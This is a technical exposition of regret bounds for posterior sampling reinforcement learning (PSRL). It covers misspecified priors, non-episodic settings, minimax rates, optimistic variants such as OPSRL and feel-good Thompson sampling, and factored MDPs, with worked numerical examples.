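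The agent updates its posterior only between episodes, so it may visit a state-action pair several times before the posterior reflects those visits. If a pair had more than H visits before the episode, one episode can at most double its count, so the confidence widths are at most √2 times what they would be with updates at every step. Pairs with fewer visits account for at most 2HSA steps in total. Each of these steps adds at most H to the regret, so together they add at most 2H²SA, which does not grow with T.

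Multiplying the pieces gives the bound of Õ(HS√(AT)), or Õ(S√(AH³K)) in terms of episodes:

| Factor | Origin |
|---|---|
| H | An error about one transition can affect the reward of all remaining steps |
| √S | The errors in up to S transition probabilities add up |
| √(SA) | The agent has to learn about SA separate pairs |
| √T | Errors that shrink as 1/√n add up to order √T |
| Logarithm | The confidence sets must be reliable for all pairs and episodes |

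The separate √S comes from the L1 distance. Goo and Hong explain that the early proof needed it because the transition probabilities Pₖ and the values W that multiply them come from the same draw. The proof therefore uses a bound that holds for every possible value function at once. Later analyses remove this factor.

The 2013 bound describes how regret grows, but it is far larger than the regret of 68.8 that PSRL had in the simulation. For an MDP as large as RiverSwim with 20-step episodes, the constants in the paper's appendix give a bound of about 318,000 after 10,000 steps, although regret cannot exceed 10,000 by then. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 16.5 million steps.

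### A wrong prior, an inexact draw or an imperfect plan

The identity equates an average over the true MDP with an average over the agent's draws, and the two agree only if the agent's prior is the distribution that the true MDP comes from. Suppose the agent in the gate example keeps its uniform priors, but both gates always open. The best policy then earns 1, while the best policies in the sampled MDPs are worth 0.372 on average, so the first bracket of the decomposition is 0.628 instead of zero. The agent earns about 0.537 in the first episode, so the second bracket is −0.165. The regret is the sum of the two brackets, 0.463, and a proof that bounded only the second would account for none of it.

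This agent will soon learn that the path is good. An agent whose prior rules out any probability above 0.2 for gate 2 would never learn this, because the path is worth at most 0.2 in every MDP it samples. It would always take the safe option and lose 0.7 per episode.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the true distribution of MDPs moves away from the prior. The regret on a single MDP is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that MDP's prior probability, and the same argument works for distributions over MDPs. If the true distribution gives no set of MDPs more than c times its prior probability, the expected regret is at most c times the Bayesian bound. Osband and colleagues apply this reasoning to any family of MDPs with positive prior probability. If the true MDP is drawn from the prior restricted to that family, regret divided by T^α tends to zero in probability for every α > 1/2.

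The draw must also come from the exact posterior. The greedy agent in the gate example plans with the average MDP instead. It expects 0.3 and earns 0.3, so its gap is zero in every episode, and all of its regret is in the bracket that an exact posterior draw would have cancelled.

Approximate samplers make smaller errors of the same kind. If the sampler's probability for any event differs from the posterior probability by at most ε, the first bracket can average up to Hε per episode. The chance that the sampled MDP leaves the confidence set also rises by up to ε, which can add another Hε. Over K episodes, the two total at most 2εT. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows a permanent loss of 0.02 per step, so a bound of order √T requires a sampler that becomes more accurate over time. Both the 2013 proof and the 2026 proof by Goo and Hong assume exact draws, and Goo and Hong list approximate inference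 and approximate planning as open directions.

Planning errors are easier to handle, because a policy whose value in the sampled MDP is within ε of the best adds at most ε to the regret per episode. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for an algorithm that runs without resets. A planning error of εₖ per step adds at most εₖ times the length of episode k to the regret. If εₖ is no more than 1/(k + 1), the regret bound grows at the same rate as it would with exact planning.

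### When the agent decides how long an episode lasts

When the environment never resets, theorists compare the agent's reward with λ(M*), the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain in the true MDP. They also have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In their 2016 note on PSRL without episodes, Osband and Van Roy give an example in which the agent's first action takes it permanently to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step, or to "hell", with no reward at all. If the agent cannot tell which action leads where, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 whatever it does. To rule out such cases, theorists usually require a *weakly communicating* MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

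Let Lₖ be the number of steps for which the agent keeps the MDP it drew in episode k. The first bracket of the decomposition becomes

Lₖ · [λ(M*) − λ(Mₖ)].

By the identity, the difference in brackets still averages zero, but its product with Lₖ may not, because Lₖ can depend on both the true MDP and the sampled policy. If episodes tend to last longer when the difference is positive, the product has a positive average. Optimistic algorithms avoid this problem because their difference is almost never positive, so multiplying it by an episode's length almost never gives a positive product.

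Osband and Van Roy show the failure in an MDP with one state and one action. The reward is always 1 or always 0, each with prior probability 1/2. The agent draws a new MDP as soon as it receives a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps without one. If the true reward is 1, the first episode ends after one step, and the agent then knows the truth. If the true reward is 0, the agent keeps its first draw for all 1,000 steps, and that draw is wrong half the time. The proof requires the sum of λ(M*) − λ(Mₖ) over 1,000 steps to have an expected value of zero, but here it is ¼ × 1 − ¼ × 1,000 = −249.75. (The note prints this value with the opposite sign, which does not affect the argument.)

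An upper bound on regret still holds if the proof leaves out a negative sum, but a small change to the resampling rule makes the sum positive. If the agent samples a new MDP as soon as it sees a reward of 0, the long episodes are those in which the true reward is 1. The sum is then +249.75, and a proof that left it out would understate the regret.

This mistake had already appeared in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari, 2014), which proposed an algorithm called Lazy PSRL. The algorithm saves computation by drawing a new model only when the agent has learned enough, measured by whether the determinant of a matrix summarising the data has doubled. The paper's main theorem gives a regret of Õ(√T) plus the total planning error. Its proof replaces λ(M*) with λ(Mₖ) at every step, although the episode a step belongs to depends on data collected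 after the draw. Osband and Van Roy concluded that the theorem should count as a conjecture, since they had refuted the proof but the result could still be true. They also expected a bound of order √T to be provable under some additional assumptions.

### Bounds for PSRL without resets

Ouyang and colleagues proved such a bound the following year. Their algorithm, TSDE, starts a new episode when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, or when the current episode is one step longer than the previous one. An episode's length still depends on what happens during it, but the second rule repairs the proof by capping that length at a limit the agent knows before it draws the MDP. The proof counts costs instead of rewards, so replacing the true length with this limit can only increase the total. The history determines the limit, so the identity applies to it. The limits add up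 to at most T plus one step per episode, so the correction is no larger than the number of episodes.

The number of episodes is at most √(2SAT log T), or about 18,000 in a million steps for an MDP the size of RiverSwim. The final regret bound is Õ(BS√(AT)), where B is an upper bound on the span, roughly the largest difference the starting state can make to the agent's total long-run reward. B replaces H in the 2013 bound, and the agent does not need to know it.

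TSDE has to count visits to every state-action pair, which is impractical when there are very many states. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Theocharous, Wen and colleagues, 2017) instead fixes the schedule in advance, making each episode twice as long as the one before, so a million steps require only about 20 draws. It proves a regret bound of Õ(√T) without a direct dependence on S or A. The proof assumes that a single number describes the unknown part of the environment, that transition probabilities change smoothly with this number, and that the squared error of the draws shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

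Longer episodes can also help the agent explore. In one RiverSwim experiment, two candidate models had the same transitions near the start, but their optimal policies moved in opposite directions there. Agents that frequently resampled a model went back and forth in this region, where they could not tell the models apart. TSDE and an agent that resampled at every step both did much worse than the agent whose episodes doubled in length.

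In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) have the agent draw a new MDP with probability 1 − γ at each step, independently of its data and policy. A reward t steps away arrives before the next draw with probability γᵗ, so the agent plans as if it discounted that reward by γᵗ. They prove a regret bound of Õ(τS√(AT)), where τ measures how long it takes to estimate a policy's average reward accurately. The proof sets 1 − γ to √(SA/T), which for 12 state-action pairs and a million steps means a new draw about every 289 steps. On RiverSwim without resets, their agent did about as well as TSDE and clearly better than the agent with doubling episodes. They object that the analysis by Theocharous and colleagues depends heavily on its technical assumptions, and that without them the regret bound would grow linearly in T.

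If the agent's goal is to maximize discounted reward, early steps count most. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) studies residual regret, the future reward the agent still stands to lose at a given time, and proves that its expected value shrinks to zero exponentially fast. The result covers continuous states and actions, under assumptions that extend earlier ones for finite MDPs.

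All these expected-regret bounds average over the prior. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022) proves a bound that holds with high probability for every MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The bound is Õ(DS√(AT)), where D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. For each frequently visited state-action pair, the algorithm draws on the order of S transition distributions from a deliberately widened posterior and lets the planner choose the most favourable. With high probability, the resulting MDP is at least nearly as good as the true one, so the proof does not need the identity. The agent can therefore safely start a new episode whenever the visits to some pair have doubled.

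## How tight the finite-state bound is, and whether it holds for every MDP

The 2013 bound on PSRL's regret, Õ(HS√(AT)), exceeds the lower bound of √(HSAT) for MDPs whose rules are the same at every step by a factor of √(HS). This factor is about 11 for RiverSwim with 20-step episodes and about 141 for an MDP with 1,000 states and the same horizon. Two later analyses, from 2017 and 2026, show that the 2013 proof overstated PSRL's regret. Both average regret over the prior, so they do not establish how PSRL performs in one particular MDP.

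### Stochastic optimism and the factor of two

Osband and Van Roy describe PSRL as *stochastically optimistic*. A random quantity X is stochastically optimistic for Y if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing convex function u. Given the history, the optimal value of the sampled MDP has the same distribution as that of the true MDP, so PSRL meets this condition with equality, even though a single draw may be too pessimistic.

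This is why a regret proof for an optimistic algorithm also yields the bound of 2f + 2 for PSRL. The true and sampled MDPs both lie in the optimistic algorithm's confidence set with high probability. Comparing each with the most favourable MDP in the set adds at most f to the bound. The remaining 2 accounts for the unlikely case that either lies outside the set.

The theorem compares PSRL with the regret bound proved for the optimistic algorithm, which may be much larger than that algorithm's actual regret. It also applies only to algorithms that select a single MDP from a confidence set. UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017 that attains the best possible rate, instead adds bonuses directly to its value estimates. Goo and Hong point out that these values may not correspond to any single MDP, so the theorem cannot transfer UCBVI's guarantee to PSRL.

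### Rectangular and elliptical confidence sets

Osband and Van Roy use an MDP without any decisions to show that the usual confidence sets are too wide. In each episode, the agent moves from a start state to one of 2N other states with equal probability, and half of these states give a reward of 1. With 100 such states and 1,000 episodes, the average reward estimates the true value of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.016. A confidence set based on the L1 distance, like that of UCRL2, allows the transition probabilities to differ from their estimates by about √(100/1,000) ≈ 0.32 in total. The most favourable MDP in the set moves a probability of 0.16 from the unrewarded states to the rewarded ones. An optimistic agent therefore values the episode at 0.66, which is ten standard errors too high.

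The same thing happens when the agent knows the transitions but has to estimate the rewards. If each of 100 mean rewards has its own confidence interval, the combined set is a box with one side per state. At its most favourable corner, all 100 estimates are too low by their full margin. Independent errors partly cancel, so the jointly plausible combinations form an ellipsoid inside the box, and the corner lies too far out by a factor of about √S. Errors at successive steps also partly cancel, so H independent errors typically sum to order √H, but for an agent that is optimistic at every step the sum is of order H.

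Some optimistic algorithms avoid the extra factor of S but have a worse dependence on H. UCRL2 needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² steps to bring the average regret per step down to ε, while MORMAX needs on the order of H⁷SA/ε². With H = 20, MORMAX's guarantee is better only if there are more than about three million states.

An optimistic agent could in principle use the ellipse itself, but finding the most favourable point of such a set can be NP-hard in linear bandits, where the mean reward is a linear function of the chosen action. Tractable optimistic algorithms for that problem use the box, which makes their regret bounds worse by a factor of √D in D dimensions. Osband and Van Roy suspect that finite MDPs pose the same difficulty but have not proved it. PSRL avoids the difficulty because it plans in only one sampled MDP.

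### The 2017 bound

Osband and Van Roy used this insight to reduce the bound to Õ(H√(SAT)) for independent Dirichlet priors on the transitions. Their main tool is a comparison between the Dirichlet distribution and a normal one. When the agent averages a fixed list of next-state values between 0 and H, using transition probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters sum to n, the average varies no more than a normal variable with standard deviation H/√n. With n = 400 and H = 20, that standard deviation is 1 for any number of next states. A bound based on the L1 distance would grow with √S.

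For an MDP the size of RiverSwim, the improvement is modest. With the constants in the proof, the bound after 10,000 steps is about 250,000, compared with 318,000 for the 2013 bound. It falls below the maximum possible regret after about 9.6 million steps instead of 16.5 million. The improvement grows with √S.

Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate is Õ(√(HSAT)) and tested this on chains with N states and N steps per episode, for N from 2 to 100. Only the policy of always moving right earns a positive expected reward. They measured how many episodes each algorithm needed to reduce average regret per episode to 0.1. They also tested *Gaussian PSRL*, which adds normal noise to the estimated values instead of sampling transitions. It satisfies the 2017 bound, but the argument behind the conjecture does not apply to it.

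| Algorithm | Rate | Predicted learning time | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | N⁵ | 32 times as long |
| Gaussian PSRL | H√(SAT) | N⁴ | 16 times as long |
| PSRL | √(HSAT) | N³ | 8 times as long |

The measured learning times matched these predictions almost exactly.

### The minimax rate under any prior

The 2017 analysis left a gap of √H and did not cover priors under which one transition probability is informative about another. Goo and Hong closed both gaps in September 2026 by proving that, under every prior, unmodified PSRL has the *minimax* rate, the smallest worst-case rate that any algorithm can achieve.

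The minimax rate depends on whether the rules of the MDP can change between steps of an episode. In a *time-homogeneous* MDP they stay the same, so the agent has SA state-action pairs to learn about. In a *time-inhomogeneous* MDP each step has its own rules, so the agent has HSA combinations of step, state and action to learn about. Since T = HK, the 2017 bound of H√(SAT) equals √(SAH³K), which is the minimax rate for time-inhomogeneous MDPs. But the 2017 bound is for time-homogeneous MDPs, where it exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of √H.

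| Analysis | Rules | Prior | Bound on Bayesian regret | Excess over minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Homogeneous | Any | Õ(S√(AH³K)) | √(SH) |
| Osband and Van Roy | Homogeneous | Independent Dirichlet | Õ(√(SAH³K)) | √H |
| Goo and Hong | Homogeneous | Any | Õ(√(SAH²K)) | None |
| Goo and Hong | Inhomogeneous | Any | Õ(√(SAH³K)) | None |

The bounds in the last two rows also contain smaller terms that do not grow with √K. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound in the third row confirms the rate that Osband and Van Roy conjectured.

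The extra √S in the 2013 bound comes from the dependence between the sampled transition probabilities Pₖ and the sampled values Vₖ. If the next-state values don't depend on the data, the observed frequencies estimate their average with an expected error of at most H/(2√n), which is 0.5 for H = 20 and 400 observations. With 100 equally likely next states, choosing the values after seeing the data to make the error as large as possible raises the expected error to about 4. In general, a bound that holds for every possible choice of values is larger by a factor of order √S.

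Goo and Hong confine this cost to a small part of the error. They insert the observed transition frequencies p̂ between the sampled and true probabilities:

(Pₖ − P*)·Vₖ = (Pₖ − p̂)·Vₖ + (p̂ − P*)·V* + (p̂ − P*)·(Vₖ − V*)

Here V* contains the optimal values in the true MDP, and each product sums over next states. At the first gate in the earlier example, the probability of opening was 0.8 in the sampled MDP and 0.5 in the true one. Reaching the second gate was worth 0.6 in the sampled MDP and 0.4 in the true one. If the first gate has opened in 6 of 10 attempts, the three terms are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which add up to the earlier error of 0.18.

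The first two terms each combine an MDP's transition probabilities with that MDP's own values. For any fixed MDP, these values do not depend on the data, so we can test whether the average next-state value under that MDP agrees with the observed next states. The true MDP passes all these tests with high probability. The history determines which MDPs pass, so the sampled MDP passes with the same probability, by the posterior sampling identity. This step needs no assumption about the prior.

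The third term still needs the looser guarantee, because Vₖ − V* depends on the data. But the term is a product of two differences, and both tend to shrink as the agent learns. The proof makes this precise by tracking variances.

### How the variance argument removes √S

After n visits, the first two terms are at most of order √(variance/n), apart from logarithms and smaller corrections. The variance is that of the next state's value under the true transition probabilities. A crude estimate allows a variance of order H² at each of the H steps, or H³ per episode. But the total reward of an episode is at most H, and Goo and Hong use the Bellman recursion to show that the variances add up to only order H², plus a correction that shrinks with the errors and the regret. Over K episodes, the total is of order H²K. The sum of 1/n over all visits is at most of order SAH, up to a logarithm, because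 each of the SAH combinations contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the errors by

√(SAH) · √(H²K) = √(SAH³K).

The third term has an additional factor of √S, so the final bound would be too large by √S if this term's variances also added up to H²K. Goo and Hong avoid this by applying the variance argument directly to the difference Vₖ − V*. The variances of this difference add up to at most 2H times the sum of the episode's regret and one-step errors, so they are small when the regret and errors are small.

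This bounds the total of errors and regret, R, by an expression that contains R itself. Up to constants and logarithms,

R ≤ a + √(bR), with a = √(SAH³K) and b = S²AH².

Since √(bR) is at most R/2 + b/2, we get R ≤ 2a + b. The extra dependence on S is entirely in b, which does not grow with the number of episodes.

b can still dominate in the early episodes. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the minimax rate falls below the maximum possible regret after about 20,000 episodes. The PSRL bound is uninformative until about two million episodes, and b remains the larger term until about 200 million. Goo and Hong regard reducing b as an open problem. The theorem also requires exact posterior draws and exact planning. The same approach gives a minimax rate for models whose transition probabilities are linear in a set of unknown parameters.

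Another line of work bounds regret using the information the agent gains. It multiplies the agent's initial uncertainty about the best policy by an *information ratio*, the squared regret of an episode divided by the information the episode provides. Goo and Hong show why it is hard to get one bound for all priors this way. In their example, the agent lands in one of 100 states at random and has to find the action that earns a reward there. If all states share the same best action out of 100, the initial uncertainty is small, but the ratio is large because each failure rules out only one action. The uncertainty is larger when each state has its own best action out of two, but the ratio is small because a single attempt reveals the best action in that state. The product is about 81 in the first case and 25 in the second. A proof that combines the larger ratio from the first case with the larger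 uncertainty from the second gives about 1,200.

### What an average says about one MDP

A bound that holds for every prior does not necessarily hold for every MDP. If the prior puts all its probability on one MDP, the agent knows the environment from the start and has no regret. We can't infer from this how an agent with a different prior would do in the same environment.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example of how large the difference can be. The agent has two actions and N equally likely models. Action 1 has a reward of 0.5 in every model. Action 2 has a reward of 1 in the first model and less than 0.5 in the others. The agent tries action 2 only when it samples the first model, and action 1 gives no information about which model is true. If the first model is true, the agent therefore has a 1 in N chance of discovering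 this at each step, and its regret grows by 0.5 per step until it does. Its expected regret over T = N steps is then at least about 0.18N, so it grows in proportion to T up to that point.

Suppose N is 1,000 and rewards have no noise, so one attempt at action 2 reveals the true model. The agent's expected regret is then about 500 if the first model is true and averages 0.3 across the other models. The Bayesian regret is only about 0.8, no matter how long the agent continues. An agent designed for the worst case would try action 2 immediately.

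Dividing the Bayesian regret by the first model's prior probability gives a bound of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 on the regret in that model. The actual regret is 500, so PSRL can lose this much in an MDP with low prior probability, and the large factor is not just a weakness of the conversion.

Under a continuous prior, the conversion applies only to sets of MDPs. An MDP the size of RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs with five free transition probabilities each, or 60 unknown probabilities in total. Uniform Dirichlet priors assign a probability of at most about 10⁻⁷⁷ to the set of MDPs in which each of these is within 0.01 of its true value. For this set, the conversion therefore multiplies the Bayesian bound by at least about 10⁷⁷, and the result bounds only the average regret over the set.

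### Pessimistic and optimistic priors

A wrong prior does more damage when it is too pessimistic. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or try an option that pays 1 with unknown probability. Under a Beta(1,9) prior, the probability that the option is better than the safe reward is 1 in 512, so posterior sampling tries it with that probability in each episode. If the option in fact always pays, the agent first tries it in episode 512 on average, after losing about 255 in total reward. One success raises the probability of trying it again in the next episode to only about 1 in 93.

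Suppose the agent has a Beta(9,1) prior and the option never pays. The agent tries the option almost every time at first, but each failure lowers its estimate. Over the first 1,000 episodes, it makes about 24 attempts and loses about 12 units of reward. Overrating an option leads the agent to collect the data that correct its mistake, which underrating it does not do.

PSRL performed well in experiments on environments that were not drawn from its prior. In 2013, Osband and colleagues reported that it learned RiverSwim quickly with a misspecified prior. In 2017, Osband and Van Roy tested it with a uniform prior on chains they had designed to be as difficult as possible, and it found the optimal policy in every run. They took their results as a sign that a worst-case bound might be provable for PSRL with a suitably diffuse prior.

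### Making the sampled model optimistic

For a fixed true MDP, the posterior sampling identity no longer cancels the unknown optimal value. The agent must sample, often enough, an MDP whose optimal value is at least as high as the true one's, and a standard posterior may not ensure this. Several authors therefore changed the algorithm.

*Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) introduced the optimistic algorithm described earlier, which lets the planner choose among many draws. For rarely visited state-action pairs, the algorithm instead moves some of the observed probability to a random state. Agrawal and Jia originally claimed a regret bound of Õ(D√(SAT)), but the proof contained a mistake, and the corrected bound is the Õ(DS√(AT)) given earlier. They also asked whether fewer draws would suffice and whether the dependence on S could be improved.

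Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, answered yes to both questions for MDPs with episodes. Their algorithm, OPSRL, changes PSRL in three ways:

1. It adds an imaginary state that gives a reward of 2 at every step and that the agent can never leave. Real rewards are at most 1. The prior treats every action as if it had already led to this state many times, so an untried action looks better than anything in the real environment. For a run of 10,000 episodes, the proof uses thousands of these imaginary transitions. Their number grows much more slowly than the number of episodes, so real observations can outweigh them in a long enough run.
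2. It divides all transition counts by a number κ before drawing from the Dirichlet distribution. With κ = 10, counts of 60 and 40 become 6 and 4. The mean stays at 0.6, but the standard deviation rises from about 0.05 to 0.15.
3. It draws J transition distributions for each state, action and step. Planning backwards from the end of the episode, it uses whichever of the J draws gives the highest average value for the next state.

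Each draw has at least about an 8% chance of being at least as favourable as the true transition distribution. Proving this is the hardest part of the argument, because it requires a precise lower bound on how often a Dirichlet draw lands far from its mean. The chance that all J draws are too pessimistic then shrinks exponentially with J. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps, 10,000 episodes and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the formula gives J = 276. With that many draws, there is at least a 97.5% chance that every combination of state, action, step and episode has at least one draw that is favourable enough. When this happens, the planned values are never below the true optimal values, and the rest of the proof follows the usual argument for optimistic algorithms.

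The resulting regret bound is Õ(√(SAH³K)) for every time-inhomogeneous tabular MDP, with a lower-order term of H³S²A. J grows logarithmically with S, so the computation per episode is the same as for PSRL up to logarithmic factors. In a grid world with 100 states, OPSRL had about the same regret as PSRL and less than UCBVI. Tiapkin and colleagues left open whether PSRL with a single draw from the ordinary posterior has a comparable guarantee. Goo and Hong's theorem does not answer this because it bounds regret averaged over the prior.

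Zhang proposed *feel-good Thompson sampling*, which changes the posterior instead of the number of draws. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by e^(λv), where v is the highest reward the model predicted for that step, up to a cap. In the two-action example, the first model predicts a highest reward of 1 and the others predict 0.5, so the first model's relative weight grows even while the agent keeps taking action 1. With a million models and 10,000 steps, ordinary Thompson sampling has only about a 1% chance of trying action 2. With λ = 1/√T = 0.01, the probability of drawing the first model reaches one half after about 2,800 steps. However, the new posterior no longer has a convenient form, so the agent generally has to sample from it approximately.

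Zhang's analysis of MDPs covers only deterministic transitions. Agarwal and Zhang extended the idea to model-based reinforcement learning in 2022 by including predicted optimal values in the likelihood, according to *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), which studies optimistic posterior sampling in shortest-path problems.

OPSRL's worst-case bound also applies to Bayesian regret under any prior. But the algorithm prescribes its own prior, which treats every state, action and step separately. An engineer who knows that two machines are the same model can therefore build that into PSRL's prior but not into OPSRL's. A guarantee can improve on the √(SAH³K) rate only if it excludes some time-inhomogeneous tabular MDPs.

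## Regret that scales with parameters in factored MDPs

A *factored MDP* is a tabular MDP in which the state is a list of variables, and the next value of each variable depends on only a small set of current variables, called its scope. The action is represented by one or more variables, which can also belong to a scope. In 2014 Osband and Van Roy proved that the regret of PSRL in such an MDP depends on the number of probabilities that describe the environment, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states.

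### Ten machines in a line

Suppose the production line described earlier has ten machines, each in one of four conditions. The line has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, so a full table of transition probabilities has about 1.1 trillion entries per action. But each machine's next condition depends only on the current conditions of itself and its two neighbours, so there are only 4³ = 64 combinations per machine. Each combination requires four probabilities, so the whole line requires 10 × 64 × 4 = 2,560 per action, treating the end machines like the rest. If the operator can choose among four line speeds, the total is 10,240.

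The probability of a joint next state is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(s′ | x) = P₁(s′₁ | x[Z₁]) × P₂(s′₂ | x[Z₂]) × … × Pₘ(s′ₘ | x[Zₘ])

Here x is the current state and action together, m is the number of state variables, Zⱼ is the scope of variable j, and x[Zⱼ] lists the current values of the variables in that scope. Such a list is called a *context*. The product form implies that the machines change independently, given the current state and action. A power cut that stops all ten at once would violate this unless the state includes a variable for the power supply.

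The reward is a sum of parts, each with its own scope, and the agent has to observe every part separately. In a factory, for example, this means recording each machine's output rather than only the total.

### The regret bound

PSRL itself needs no changes. The prior only has to encode the graph, so that every MDP the agent draws has the right scopes. Let Jⱼ be the number of contexts for variable j, Nⱼ the number of values it can take, and Rᵢ the number of contexts for part i of the reward. Leaving out terms that do not grow with √T, the theorem states that the expected regret is

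Õ( Σᵢ √(Rᵢ·T) + E[Ψ] · Σⱼ √(Jⱼ·Nⱼ·T) ).

The first sum bounds the regret from learning the rewards, and the second bounds the regret from learning the transitions. Ψ is the span, the largest difference in optimal value between two starting states, and E[Ψ] is its average under the prior.

The bound is simpler when all m variables take N values, every scope contains ζ variables, and the reward has m − 1 parts. Each scope then has J = N^ζ contexts, and the expected regret is at most

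15 · m · H · √(J·N·T·log(2mJT)).

In the example, m = 10 and N = 4. Each scope contains three machines and the line speed, so J = 4⁴ = 256. The table shows the factor that multiplies √T for 20-step episodes, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column is the lower bound for learners given no information about the structure.

| Machines | Joint states | Factored bound, mH√(JN) | 2013 bound, HS√A | Lower bound without structure, √(HSA) |
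|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 6,400 | 4.2 × 10⁷ | 9,200 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 19,200 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 9.6 × 10⁹ |

Tripling the line from 10 to 30 machines triples the factored bound, while the lower bound for other learners grows about a millionfold. The omitted constant and logarithm multiply the factored bound by about 90, so with 10 machines the full bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 320 billion steps. With 30 machines, the factored bound's advantage is so large that the constants hardly matter.

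The bound is still exponential in the size of the scopes. If each machine depended on two more machines, J would be 16 times as large and the bound four times as large.

### Counting visits to each scope

As in the 2013 proof, regret reduces to a sum of one-step errors along the agent's path. Each error has a reward part and a transition part. The transition part is at most half the sampled MDP's span times the L1 distance between the sampled and true transition distributions. With a million possible next states, the agent could not estimate a full distribution accurately in any reasonable time.

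Osband and Van Roy show that the L1 distance between two product distributions is at most the sum of the distances between their factors. Suppose one machine has probability 0.5 of working at the next step in the true MDP and 0.6 in the sampled one, and a second machine has probabilities 0.7 and 0.8. The two distributions for each machine are 0.2 apart, so the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance between the joint distributions over the four outcomes is 0.26.

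The proof can therefore give each variable its own confidence set and visit counts. The earlier counting argument then runs over the J contexts of a scope instead of the SA state-action pairs. Each factor has only N possible outcomes, so the L1 distance contributes √N instead of √S. This gives √(JNT) for each variable, which the proof sums over the m variables.

Every step gives the agent one observation of each of the ten machines, even in a joint state it has never seen. After 10,000 steps, the agent has an average of 39 observations for each of a machine's 256 contexts, but it has visited at most 10,000 of the 4.2 million joint state-action pairs.

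### Comparison with UCRL-Factored

Osband and Van Roy also analysed UCRL-Factored, a version of UCRL2 with a separate confidence set for each factor. Its bound has nearly the same form, but the diameter D (the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect) replaces the average span.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter and can be exponentially smaller. Suppose each of the ten machines jams with probability 1/2 at every step, regardless of what happened before. All ten jam together once every 1,024 steps on average, so the diameter is at least 1,024. But a jam affects only the current step's reward, so the span is at most 1. With 30 machines, the diameter exceeds a billion, while the span is still at most 1.

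UCRL-Factored does have a stronger guarantee than PSRL, because its bound holds with high probability for every MDP with the given graph, while PSRL's holds only on average over the prior. REGAL, another optimistic algorithm, has a high-probability bound that depends on the span instead of the diameter. Osband and Van Roy note that REGAL could be extended to factored MDPs, but that no practical implementation exists, even with a planner for factored MDPs.

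### Tighter rates for a known graph

*Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) improved the rate with two optimistic algorithms. F-UCBVI removes the factor √N, and F-EULER also removes a factor of √H. For the ten-machine line, the coefficient of √T falls from 6,400 to 3,200 with F-UCBVI and to about 720 with F-EULER.

Adding up a separate exploration bonus for each variable does not cover the whole estimation error, because errors in different variables interact. Suppose a reward requires two machines to work at the next step, which they do with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, while the agent estimates 0.6 and 0.5. The agent then expects both to work with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. The error in the first machine's estimate alone contributes 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to this difference, and the error in the second's alone contributes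 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The remaining 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 comes from the two errors together. Tian and colleagues add a bonus for each pair of variables to cover this interaction. The pairwise bonus shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so it matters mainly in early episodes.

How close these rates are to optimal depends on the graph. For example, if actions never influence the transitions, an agent loses nothing by not knowing the transitions. When every variable depends on itself and on at least one part of the action, Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(HJT), where J is the value for the largest scope. F-EULER matches this bound up to a factor of m, which they treat as logarithmic because m is at most log₂ S.

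*Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proved a stronger lower bound for environments that never reset. The proof places a separate bandit problem in each context of each variable and forces the agent to solve these problems one at a time. Regret must then grow exponentially with the scope size and, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to √m. An optimistic algorithm by Chen and colleagues attains this rate but takes exponential time.

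These sharper upper bounds are for optimistic algorithms. Goo and Hong's minimax theorem allows any prior, so it covers PSRL with a prior that encodes a graph, but its bound still depends on S and A.

### Cheap learning, expensive planning

A factored MDP that is easy to learn can still be hard to solve. In the machine line, influence spreads one machine per step, so the last machine's condition can affect the first machine nine steps later. The best line speed may therefore depend on all ten conditions. Even when the transition probabilities fit in a small table, the value function may need a separate entry for every joint state.

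Ordinary backward planning would take about 88 trillion multiplications per episode for ten machines and 10³⁸ for thirty. Osband and Van Roy acknowledge that finding an optimal policy can take exponential time in the worst case, and they assume a planner is available. Their theorem allows the policy for episode k to fall short of the sampled MDP's optimum by up to √(H/k), which adds at most 2√T to the regret. But approximate planners for factored MDPs do not always achieve this accuracy.

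An optimistic agent also has to search its confidence set. DORL, an algorithm from *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2020), avoids a separate search by planning in an imaginary MDP, where the agent picks both a real action and a next state towards which it shifts all the uncertain probability. This MDP is also factored, so an ordinary factored planner can solve it. PSRL doesn't need this construction because each MDP it draws already has the known graph.

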